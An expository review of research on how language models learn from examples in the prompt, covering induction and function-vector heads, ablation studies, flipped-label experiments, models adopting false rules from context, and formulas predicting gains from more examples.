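The procedure works whatever A and B are, even if they are random tokens, and researchers identify induction heads by running models on repeated random sequences. The procedure can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* just before and just after induction heads formed. Afterwards, the model predicted repeated names better, but it did worse on the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

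Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads produce most in-context learning, and they had good causal evidence for this in small models. Removing the induction heads greatly reduced the fall in loss along the context, and nearly eliminated it in the simplest models. An induction head needs information from an earlier layer, so a one-layer model can't form one, and one-layer models never developed much of a fall in loss. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form an induction head, one-layer models developed the fall in loss too.

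For large models, the evidence was mostly about timing. Induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the fall in loss along the context grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. Because this measure stops changing after the first 1% or 2% of a large model's training, it is unlikely to capture everything the model later learns to do with context.

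Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model went beyond literal copying. One linked words to their counterparts in English, French and German versions of a passage. Another, tested on text where each line followed one of four templates, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template as the current one. Both also passed the test for copying random sequences. These examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning, but they don't show how much.

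### Function-vector heads

A model can't answer by copying when the answer isn't in the prompt. Given a list of words with their opposites and then the word "big", it has to produce "small" from what it learned in training. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a small set of attention heads carries a compact representation of the task in prompts like this one.

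To find these heads, they ran a model on many prompts that demonstrated a task and averaged each head's output at the final token. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated anything. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer:

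effect of head *a* = *P*(correct answer | shuffled prompt, with *a* set to its average) − *P*(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

A head with a large effect supplies information about the task that the shuffled examples lack. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest averages. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448 heads. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

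They then added the vector to the model's own vector at the final token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. The zero-shot prompts contained only the input word, with no instruction. The test used only questions that the model could answer after ten examples.

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with function vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with function vector |
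|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Without it, GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with the vector added it did so 68% of the time.

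Adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector identifies the task and triggers later layers to perform it. A larger model could therefore do better at few-shot tasks because its heads identify the task more clearly, or because the rest of the network is better at performing it. The table doesn't show which, because the 70-billion-parameter model, which responded most strongly, came from a different family, and the 20-billion-parameter model responded no more than the one with 6 billion.

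Function-vector heads are easy to confuse with induction heads because they mostly attend to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would, and some of them pass the induction test.

### Removing each type of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) directly compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. They disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. They had identified the function-vector heads using other tasks.

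Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both scores, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other. Disabling the strongest induction heads therefore also disables some heads that carry task information. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they disabled induction heads, and vice versa.

With that control, disabling induction heads had little effect on few-shot accuracy, while disabling function-vector heads lowered it substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Induction and function-vector heads mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

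Part of the widening could be an artefact, because a small model that answers few questions correctly has little accuracy to lose, whichever heads the researchers disable. But this doesn't explain why disabling induction heads reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads in the larger models, which had more to lose.

The loss measure, which is how much the loss falls from the 50th token to the 500th, gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced this fall more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank with model size. In the smallest models, disabling either type had little more effect than disabling random heads.

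In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model and on two variants that build up their layers differently. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, and the loss measure depended more on induction heads. They also plotted the increase in loss at each position when they disabled each type of head. Disabling function-vector heads raised loss by a roughly constant amount after the first few tokens, while the increase from disabling induction heads grew along the text.

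That damage raises loss equally at the 50th and the 500th token, so it disappears when one loss is subtracted from the other. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for predicting late tokens, but the difference score barely reflects this. The subtraction also hides the lead that larger models gain in the first ten tokens. Some of that lead may come from function-vector heads, though none of these studies tested this.

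One of the variants also shows how the difference between early and late loss can mislead. It applies a block of layers twice, which leaves it with about 2.45 billion separate parameters. Its loss fell more from early to late tokens than the ordinary model's did, but only because it started higher, and it was still higher at the end of the text. On this measure alone, the weaker predictor would look like the better in-context learner. Kapl and colleagues trained each variant only once, so small differences between the three could be chance.

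### Copying and the loss measure

If the fall in loss comes mostly from copying, then a model that never learned to copy should not show that fall but should keep its other in-context abilities. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. It had one billion parameters, and its training loss excluded every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier repetition, which removed 31.7% of the training signal. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model on the same 41.7 billion tokens.

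The altered model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences, and it was worse at tasks whose answer appears in the prompt. On tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital, both models developed few-shot ability at about the same point in training. The altered model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference. When no example shared its answer with the question, it did better on 26 of 28, which suggests that the ordinary model had been getting some answers by copying them from the examples.

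The loss measure did not reflect any of this. It rose suddenly in the ordinary model and got worse during training in the altered one. When Sahin and colleagues recalculated it using only positions where copying could not help, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable.

A stricter version of the experiment had less favourable results. It also ignored near-copies, such as the same word with and without a space before it, and so discarded 52.5% of the training signal. Of the 24 tasks with significant differences, that model did better than the ordinary one on only 7. When no example contained the answer, it did better on 16 of 26. Sahin and colleagues point out that this much masking also removes useful information unrelated to copying.

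In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads only after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They speculated that copying is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. In the experiment described earlier, the altered model developed function-vector heads with far fewer and weaker induction heads, so strong copying can't be required, though it may be the usual route.

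### Flat loss scores and rising few-shot accuracy

These results explain how few-shot accuracy can rise with size while the loss score stays flat. The score depends heavily on copying, which very small models already do well, and it subtracts out any advantage a model has by the 50th token. Few-shot accuracy depends on identifying the task and being able to do it, and a model can improve at both without changing its score. The tests by Chen and colleagues fit this account, since larger Llama models were usually better at learning rules but hardly better at copying.

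The explanation does not show why larger models gain more from examples. Disabling heads shows how much a model relies on them at its present size, but not whether the heads themselves improve as models grow. Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend with size in function-vector scores across their models. The scores were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and low in both the smallest Pythia model and Llama 2 7B. Much of the improvement with size could come from later layers carrying out the task better.

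Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models are also small by current standards. All of them have fewer than 13 billion parameters. In the GPT-3 family, the clearest jump in learning from examples came between 13 and 175 billion parameters, on the task of removing symbols from a word.

Induction heads still matter for some kinds of context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose patterns they had to learn from the context. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than it did with them. An agent that has to repeat an order number or a file path exactly needs copying, even if copying contributes little to finding antonyms.

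### Evidence from larger models

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) studied OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly the loss on the correct answer responded to each head's output. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important, and tested the model on 14 language tasks with zero, one and five examples.

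Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the attention heads were removed. Those heads hold 15.7 billion parameters, almost a quarter of the model. Accuracy was much more sensitive to removing feed-forward networks. It began to drop sharply once about 20% of them were removed in tests without examples, and about 10% in tests with examples. Removing 60% of the heads and 20% of the feed-forward networks together lowered accuracy by four points in the five-example test.

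The experiment doesn't show that in-context learning needs only a fraction of a large model, or that a much smaller model would do as well. It tested a single model, so it can't compare sizes, and a network that can work without some of its parts after training may still have needed them during training. Bansal and colleagues suggest that large models may be undertrained for in-context learning, in which case better training would make use of the idle heads.

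The choice of tasks also weakens the result. The 14 tasks include HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC Challenge, on which GPT-3 gained almost nothing from examples. A model can keep its accuracy on such tasks even if it loses the ability to learn from the prompt. A better test would measure how much the examples improve accuracy as heads are removed.

Bansal and colleagues also looked for induction heads in OPT-66B and found a small set, which overlapped with the heads that mattered for the tasks. The overlap was stronger for heads that mattered when the prompt included examples than for heads that mattered when it did not. They took this as support for the broad role that Olsson and colleagues had proposed for induction heads. But they did not separate induction heads from function-vector heads, which Todd and colleagues had not yet described. Yin and Steinhardt argue that this kind of overlap made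 induction heads look more important than they are.

Results are less consistent in later work on larger or newer models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion. Adding the vectors did not make the Gemma 3 models perform the task without examples. Those models may encode tasks differently, or the method may need adjusting for them.

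Two types of head also don't account for everything that models do with examples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used prompts in which every sum was off by one, such as 1 + 1 = 3, so a model had to add normally and then apply an unfamiliar extra step. A group of heads supplied the "+1", each contributing a different part of it, and none of them was among the function-vector heads. The same mechanism appeared in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and, less consistently, Mistral 7B. Even the function-vector heads may not be a single type. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), a study of Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, divides them into "writers" and "cancellers".

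## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

A model can use demonstrations to recognise a task it learned in training, or to learn a new rule from how the examples pair inputs with answers. To tell the two apart, researchers put wrong or meaningless labels in the examples. Their results suggest that even small models recognise familiar tasks, and that larger models are better at learning new rules, including rules that contradict what they learned in training.

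Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the two abilities task recognition and task learning. In pure task recognition, a model uses what the inputs look like and which labels occur, but not which label belongs to which input. Its prediction for a new input *x* then satisfies

*P*(*y* | *x*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) = *P*(*y* | *x*, {*x*ᵢ}, {*y*ᵢ})

so shuffling the labels among the examples would change nothing. In task learning, the model uses the pairs themselves to pick up a mapping it did not have before.

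### One prompt with three sets of labels

Suppose the shop's prompt contains two labelled reviews, "Arrived broken" and "My son loves it", followed by a new one, "Stopped working after a week".

| | Normal labels | Flipped labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arrived broken" | negative | positive | foo |
| "My son loves it" | positive | negative | bar |
| Answer to the new review from prior knowledge | negative | negative | a guess |
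| Answer to the new review from the pairing | negative | positive | foo |

With normal labels, recognition and learning lead to the same answer, so a high score doesn't show which of them the model used.

When the labels in the examples are flipped, recognising the known task and learning the new one lead to opposite answers. Researchers usually still score answers against the true labels, so a model that ignores the flipped labels keeps its old score, while one that follows them scores badly. A model that got 90% right with normal labels would fall to 10% if it flipped every answer. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, since the model could be guessing or following the examples on half of the reviews.

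Meaningless labels remove the conflict. A model that knows a review is a complaint still can't tell whether to answer "foo" or "bar", so it can score reliably above 50% only by using how the examples pair reviews with labels. But once it recognises that the examples contrast complaints with praise, it only has to learn which word goes with which. Pan and colleagues accept that this kind of learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

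### Random labels in small and large models

Early evidence suggested that models use the examples in a prompt to recognise a task they already know, rather than to learn a new one. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that scores hardly fell. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets with 16 examples in each prompt. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly every set-up, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Models also scored higher with examples whose labels were all wrong than with no examples.

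Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. When the labels stayed the same but the example inputs came from unrelated text, most set-ups lost between 3 and 16 points. When the labels were random English words, models that predicted the label directly lost between 5 and 16 points. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

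The result has two limits. In a task with two classes, a random label is right half the time, so random labels give no consistent evidence for a different rule. Most of the experiments also used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the two largest models were run on only six of the 26 tests.

Pan and colleagues then measured recognition and learning separately at different model sizes. They used 16 classification datasets and three model families: GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion, and OPT from 350 million to 66 billion. The examples in the prompts had correct labels, random labels, or abstract labels such as numbers. For the abstract labels, they removed the instructions and assigned numbers to classes anew for every prompt, so that a model's existing association of "0" with "negative", for example, would not help it.

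With random labels, accuracy was roughly the same at every size and with any number of examples. It was already above chance with eight examples, by about 10 points for the smallest GPT-3 model and about 5 for the smallest OPT model. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with size, and larger models improved more with additional examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with normal ones, but LLaMA 65B did not.

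These results largely explain why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. In small models, correct labels add little to what random ones already provide. The difference grows with size because larger models use the correct pairing. It also depends on the task, as accuracy with abstract labels rose more steeply for sentiment than for the harder problem of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The study covered only classification, so it doesn't show whether the same division holds when an agent has to learn a procedure.

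Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities also compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger. When they combined two small models adaptively, the two outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

### Labels that contradict what a model knows

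Flipped labels are a harder test than meaningless ones because the model has to act against the usual meaning of a word. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave both tests to five model families: GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM. They used seven language tasks, normally with 16 examples per class and 100 test items per dataset. They left one task out of the flipped-label test because it had six classes.

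When every label in the examples was flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Following the flipped labels every time would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model followed them most of the time. The accuracy of small models barely changed and often stayed above 50%. The accuracy of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters fell only to about chance. The flipped examples stopped the model from using the labels' normal meanings, but it did not adopt the flipped ones.

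OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so cleaner evidence about size comes from Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and share the same training data and procedure. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the size at which models began to learn the labels from context depended on the task. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller models were around chance and only PaLM-540B was well above it. On a hate-speech task, the rise came earlier, between 8 and 62 billion parameters. On sentiment, even small models did better than chance.

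Larger models also did better outside familiar language tasks. In one test, each example was a list of 16 random whole numbers with a label, and the model had to infer a hidden linear rule that divided the lists into two groups. Recognising a known task helps little here, because the numbers have no meaning outside the prompt. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19%, while smaller ones beat it by at most 9%.

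Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, had opposite effects on the two tests. With meaningless labels, Flan-PaLM-8B, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM-8B, outperformed the original by 9.6% and nearly matched PaLM-62B. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, whereas accuracy in the ordinary PaLM family fell as low as 31%. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models better at learning new labels but strengthens their reliance on familiar meanings even more. A plausible reason is that the tuning data uses ordinary words as labels, so it rewards relying on their meanings.

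But instruction tuning doesn't always prevent a model from overriding familiar labels. Text-davinci-002 had the largest fall, and it belongs to the InstructGPT family, which OpenAI also trained to follow instructions. Its result could differ because of its size, data or tuning method.

Newer small models still have trouble with flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy against the true labels for one of them, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

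| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Topic of news articles | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

On film reviews, the model followed the flipped labels about half the time. On duplicate questions, examples whose labels were all wrong raised accuracy by 31 points, which is strong evidence of recognition of a known task. Apparently, the model identified the task from the examples, and their wrong labels had little effect on its answers.

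Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The main measure, a "semantic override rate", counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ, so the rate is zero by definition. The accuracy figures are informative, but on sentiment tasks accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points with one flipped example and by more than 40 with eight, so more examples might have lowered it further. The prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment, which contradicts the flipped examples.

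Some even smaller models have learned flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested models including Zamba2, with 1.2 billion parameters, and Mamba2, with 1.3 billion, which use different designs from an ordinary transformer. It reports that all of the models learned the flipped labels from examples, on tasks such as labelling text as hateful, neutral or not hateful. Model size, the task, the prompt and the training evidently all affect whether a model learns flipped labels.

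### Whether the ability appears suddenly

Jerry Wei and colleagues call overriding familiar labels an emergent ability, which Jason Wei and colleagues define as an ability that only larger models have. But a gradual change can look like a sharp jump on a graph because of how researchers measure it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) identify three causes: a score that distorts gradual progress, too few test items to detect weak performance, and too few large models.

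Their main example is an answer with several tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer of *L* tokens counts only when every token is right, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

For a five-token answer, raising *p*, the chance of getting each token right, from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the right option had the highest probability.

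The labels in these tests are short, so the number of tokens matters little. Scoring only the most probable label could matter more. Suppose three models of increasing size assign probabilities of 25%, 45% and 65% to the flipped label on a typical review. The probability rises in equal steps, but the answer changes only between the second and third models.

The work on flipped and meaningless labels also used few test items and few large models. With 100 test items, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a small model with a slight ability to learn "foo" and "bar" would look as if it were guessing. Each PaLM model is roughly eight times the size of the one before, so a gradual improvement between 62 and 540 billion parameters would look like a jump.

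Text-davinci-002 followed flipped examples on most items, while small models ignored them. Neither the score nor the sample size can explain this large difference between models, but the evidence does not establish that the ability appears suddenly.

Some thresholds remain even with better measurement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training on MMLU and a similar Chinese test, C-Eval. Performance improved only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score, which is the squared error in the probabilities. But these tests mostly measure knowledge, and the threshold was in loss rather than model size.

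A fair test for flipped labels would track the flipped label's probability across many closely spaced model sizes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) measured that probability on financial news, but varied the number of examples instead of model size. The model needed far more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona.

### Sensitivity to errors in the examples

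If larger models make more use of the pairing, errors in the pairing should hurt them more. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect mathematically in two simplified models.

The first is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no non-linear steps, trained on linear regression. Each prompt contains inputs *x* with labels *y* = *w* · *x*, where the hidden weights *w* differ from prompt to prompt. Shi and colleagues measure the model's size by the rank *r* of a matrix in the attention head, which is the number of independent input directions the model can use. They prove that the best model of rank *r* uses the *r* directions in which the inputs vary most.

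Now suppose a test prompt has *M* examples whose labels contain random errors with variance *σ*². If the model trained on long prompts, its expected squared error is approximately

‖*ξ*‖² + (1/*M*) [(*r* + 1)‖*s*‖² + *r*‖*ξ*‖² + *rσ*²]

Here ‖*s*‖² is the strength of the part of the task that lies in the directions the model uses, and ‖*ξ*‖² is the strength of the part it misses. A larger *r* shrinks the missed part but multiplies the effect of label errors and of chance variation in the inputs, because each extra direction adds noise.

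If a small model already covers everything relevant, extra directions can only increase the error. Increasing the rank from *r* to *r*′ adds about (*r*′ − *r*)(‖*s*‖² + *σ*²)/*M*. When ‖*s*‖² = *σ*² = 1, eight extra directions add about 1 to the error with 16 examples and 0.1 with 160.

The second simplified model has two layers and several attention heads, and its size is the number of heads. The label depends on whether two hidden features agree. When only two of eight features are important, the best four-head model covers those two, while the best eight-head model covers all eight. Both pick up the useful signal, but the smaller one picks up half as much noise.

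Experiments on real models fit this account. Shi and colleagues tested Llama models of several sizes on prompts with flipped labels. As the share of flipped labels rose, the larger models lost more accuracy. The researchers also added an irrelevant sentence to each input. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the relevant text, while Llama 2 70B attended to both.

The theory explains scattered errors better than it explains flipped labels. In the regression model, flipping the sign of every label turns *w* into −*w*, which is an equally likely task, and the labels have no prior meaning for a model to override. In real flipped-label tests, the labels also follow a consistent new rule, but they are familiar words whose usual meanings conflict with it. Shi and colleagues treat the resulting fall in accuracy as sensitivity to noise, whereas Jerry Wei and colleagues treat the same kind of fall as successful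 learning. The right description depends on whether the prompt's writer intended the model to follow the labels.

### Current models given false rules and facts

Later tests replace flipped labels with false statements about the world, where following the context is clearly a mistake. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 test items from 700 false theories in subjects from physics to history. In one item, a user presents a personal theory that the net force on a moving object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time. The user gives three worked examples of the theory, then asks for the actual average net force on a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The theory gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8 newtons, because force depends on the change in velocity.

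The main score, the reality rate, is the share of correct answers among answers that match either the truth or the false theory. Of the six commercial and open models, all from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 55.1%. The other five scored between 13.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 44.8% (Kimi K3), which means these five gave the false theory's answer more often than the true one.

The worked examples caused much of the drop in the reality rate. In base Qwen3 models, which have had only pretraining, removing the examples raised the rate by about 30 points on average, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by less than 8. Li and colleagues also compared these models by size, measuring ordinary in-context learning with ICLEval, the test of copying and rule learning.

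| Qwen3 base model | ICLEval accuracy | Reality rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 44.9% | 27.6% |
| 4 billion | 67.2% | 27.7% |
| 8 billion | 69.7% | 27.5% |
| 14 billion | 72.3% | 24.1% |

Resistance to false rules stayed flat up to 8 billion parameters and fell only in the largest model, by about three points. This is weak support for the overall inverse trend that Li and colleagues describe, in which larger models resist false rules less. The figures do clearly show that models became much better at learning rules without becoming better at judging whether a rule applies. Fine-tuning can widen this gap. Training Qwen3-14B on examples with arbitrary labels raised its ICLEval score to 77.2% and cut its reality rate to 8.3%.

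Some of the failures may be due to how the prompts were worded. A person given a stranger's theory and three worked examples might reasonably assume the stranger wants a fourth. But the question in the example is about the *actual* force, and an agent that answers 24 newtons in such a case could do real harm.

Models follow the prompt over their training even more readily on single facts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models first answered without the sentence and then saw it introduced as a new source that disagreed.

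In that second set-up, models were more likely to keep their answers about well-known subjects. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false sentence 85% of the time for the most obscure third of the questions and 54% for the most popular third. So prior knowledge still affects current models' answers, but mostly when something in the prompt leads them to use it.

Models still make the opposite mistake of relying on memorised knowledge when the context contradicts it. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave fine-tuned models reasoning problems with a changed rule and found a strong tendency to ignore the change. Some of the contexts that Dou and colleagues wrote also contradict real history or science, and ignoring the context was a common reason for failure on their benchmark. They don't score those contexts separately, so their results can't show how often memorised knowledge caused the failures.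 A model can easily repeat a short false sentence, but it has to apply a changed rule over several steps of reasoning, and it may return to the usual rule along the way.

### Correct and incorrect context in an agent

A model that follows its context more closely also follows mistakes in that context more closely. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 45 days, while most shops in the model's training data allow 30. The agent has to follow the shop's rule instead of the 30-day limit it would normally expect. But if a note from an earlier task wrongly gives the limit as 90 days, the agent's tendency to follow its context leads it to approve refunds that it should refuse.

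Designers can strengthen the tendency on purpose. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) describes a system whose prompt instructs the model to trust the context whenever it contradicts prior knowledge, and not to correct or fact-check the context. The instruction suits a task set in a fictional legal system, but in an agent that reads customer emails, web pages and its own old notes, it would remove one of the few checks on false information.

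Telling the model which source to use for a question is more selective, but it isn't reliable. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer from their own knowledge, they still gave the false answer between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The instruction also doesn't help with the shop's return limit, which the model can't know from training. To catch the wrong note, the harness would have to compare it with the shop's current rules before the agent acts on it.

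Labels are easier to fix. If a shop's database uses "positive" for reviews that report a fault, the model has to work against the word's usual meaning. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that models almost always did better with unrelated labels than with flipped ones, so a neutral code such as "A7" should work better, and the harness can translate it back. If the labels can't change, fine-tuning is another option. In a test with the meanings of "yes" and "no" reversed, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting with examples did very badly and fine-tuning did much better.

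## Formulas for the gain from more examples

A builder whose prompt works fairly well with four examples may want to know how much forty would help before collecting them. Predicting this requires a formula for how performance changes with the number of examples. Such a formula would also help show how model size affects in-context learning, because comparing accuracy with and without examples can't show whether a larger model started ahead, learned faster or had a higher limit.

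### A power law in the number of examples

The simplest candidate is a power law. With *n* examples in the prompt,

loss = *Cn*^(−*a*) + *K*

where the loss is the model's loss on the correct next answer. This is the form that Xiong and colleagues used for context length, with examples in place of tokens. *K* is the part of the loss that no number of examples removes, *C* is the removable part when there is one example, and *a* sets how fast that part shrinks.

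Suppose *C* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *K* = 0.2. The loss is 1.2 with one example, 0.7 with four, 0.45 with 16 and 0.325 with 64. Every fourfold increase in examples halves the part of the loss above *K*, so going from one example to four lowers the loss by 0.5, while going from 16 to 64 lowers it by 0.125.

A power law can't describe zero-shot performance because its first term is infinite at *n* = 0. A bounded version, *C*(1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−*a*) + *K*, fixes this by adding a constant, *n*₀. Both versions assume that each new example helps less than the one before and that no example hurts.

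### A model that weighs candidate tasks

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different formula from a theory of what the examples do. In this theory, the model is unsure which task the prompt contains and uses the examples to narrow it down:

1. Before any examples, each candidate task has a weight, called its prior, and the weights sum to one.
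2. Each task gives some probability to the example that comes next. "Arrived broken", labelled negative, is likely if the task is to judge sentiment and unlikely if it is to name the product.
3. Bayes' theorem multiplies each task's weight by the probability it gave to the example, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one again.
4. The model's prediction for the next example is the average of the tasks' predictions, using the current weights.

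To turn this into a simple curve, Arora and colleagues assume that all the examples are identical. Then *n* examples multiply a task's weight by the same probability *n* times. With one right task and one wrong task, the probability of a correct next example is

*P*(*n*) = [*ρ*⁺(*P*⁺)^(*Kn*+1) + *ρ*⁻(*P*⁻)^(*Kn*+1)] / [*ρ*⁺(*P*⁺)^(*Kn*) + *ρ*⁻(*P*⁻)^(*Kn*)]

Here *ρ*⁺ and *ρ*⁻ are the priors on the right and wrong tasks, and *P*⁺ and *P*⁻ are the probabilities of a correct example under each task. *K* is an efficiency coefficient, unrelated to the *K* in the power law. It adjusts for the fact that one example may count for more or less than one full update, since real examples contain several tokens and differ in how informative they are.

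If *P*⁺ = 0.8, *P*⁻ = 0.2, *K* = 1 and the prior on the right task is 0.1, the probability of a correct answer with no examples is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The first example is four times as likely under the right task as under the wrong one, so it raises the weight on the right task from 10% to 31% and the probability of a correct answer to 0.385. After two, three and four examples, the probability is 0.584, 0.726 and 0.780. It cannot exceed 0.8, because a model that puts all its weight on the right task still gives a correct answer a probability of 0.8.

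In this case the second example adds more than the first, which a power law can't reproduce. Improvement starts even more slowly when the right task has a lower prior. With a prior of 0.001, the model needs about five examples before it assigns the right task the same probability as the wrong one. With a prior of 0.1, it needs between one and two. A prior a hundred times lower therefore requires only three or four more examples, provided each one is this informative.

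### Three ways for size to help

A larger model could have a better prior, update faster or have a higher ceiling. The table changes one constant at a time.

| Examples | Original model | Better prior (0.5) | Faster updating (*K* = 2) | Higher ceiling (*P*⁺ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.260 | 0.500 | 0.260 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.680 | 0.584 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.765 | 0.780 | 0.736 |
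| 3 | 0.726 | 0.791 | 0.799 | 0.892 |
| 4 | 0.780 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.937 |
| Gain from four examples | 0.520 | 0.298 | 0.540 | 0.662 |

Doubling *K* halves the number of examples needed to reach any given probability but leaves the ceiling at 0.8. Of the three changes, it is the purest improvement in in-context efficiency. A better prior helps most before the first example, so it shrinks the gain. The model with the better prior would look like the worst learner in the table if judged by its gain, although it beats the original at every number of examples. GPT-3's results on trivia questions look like this case, with a high zero-shot score and a small gain.

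Raising the ceiling increases the gain, mainly because the model does the task better once it has identified it. The model also learns slightly faster, because a correct example now favours the right task by a factor of 4.75 instead of 4.

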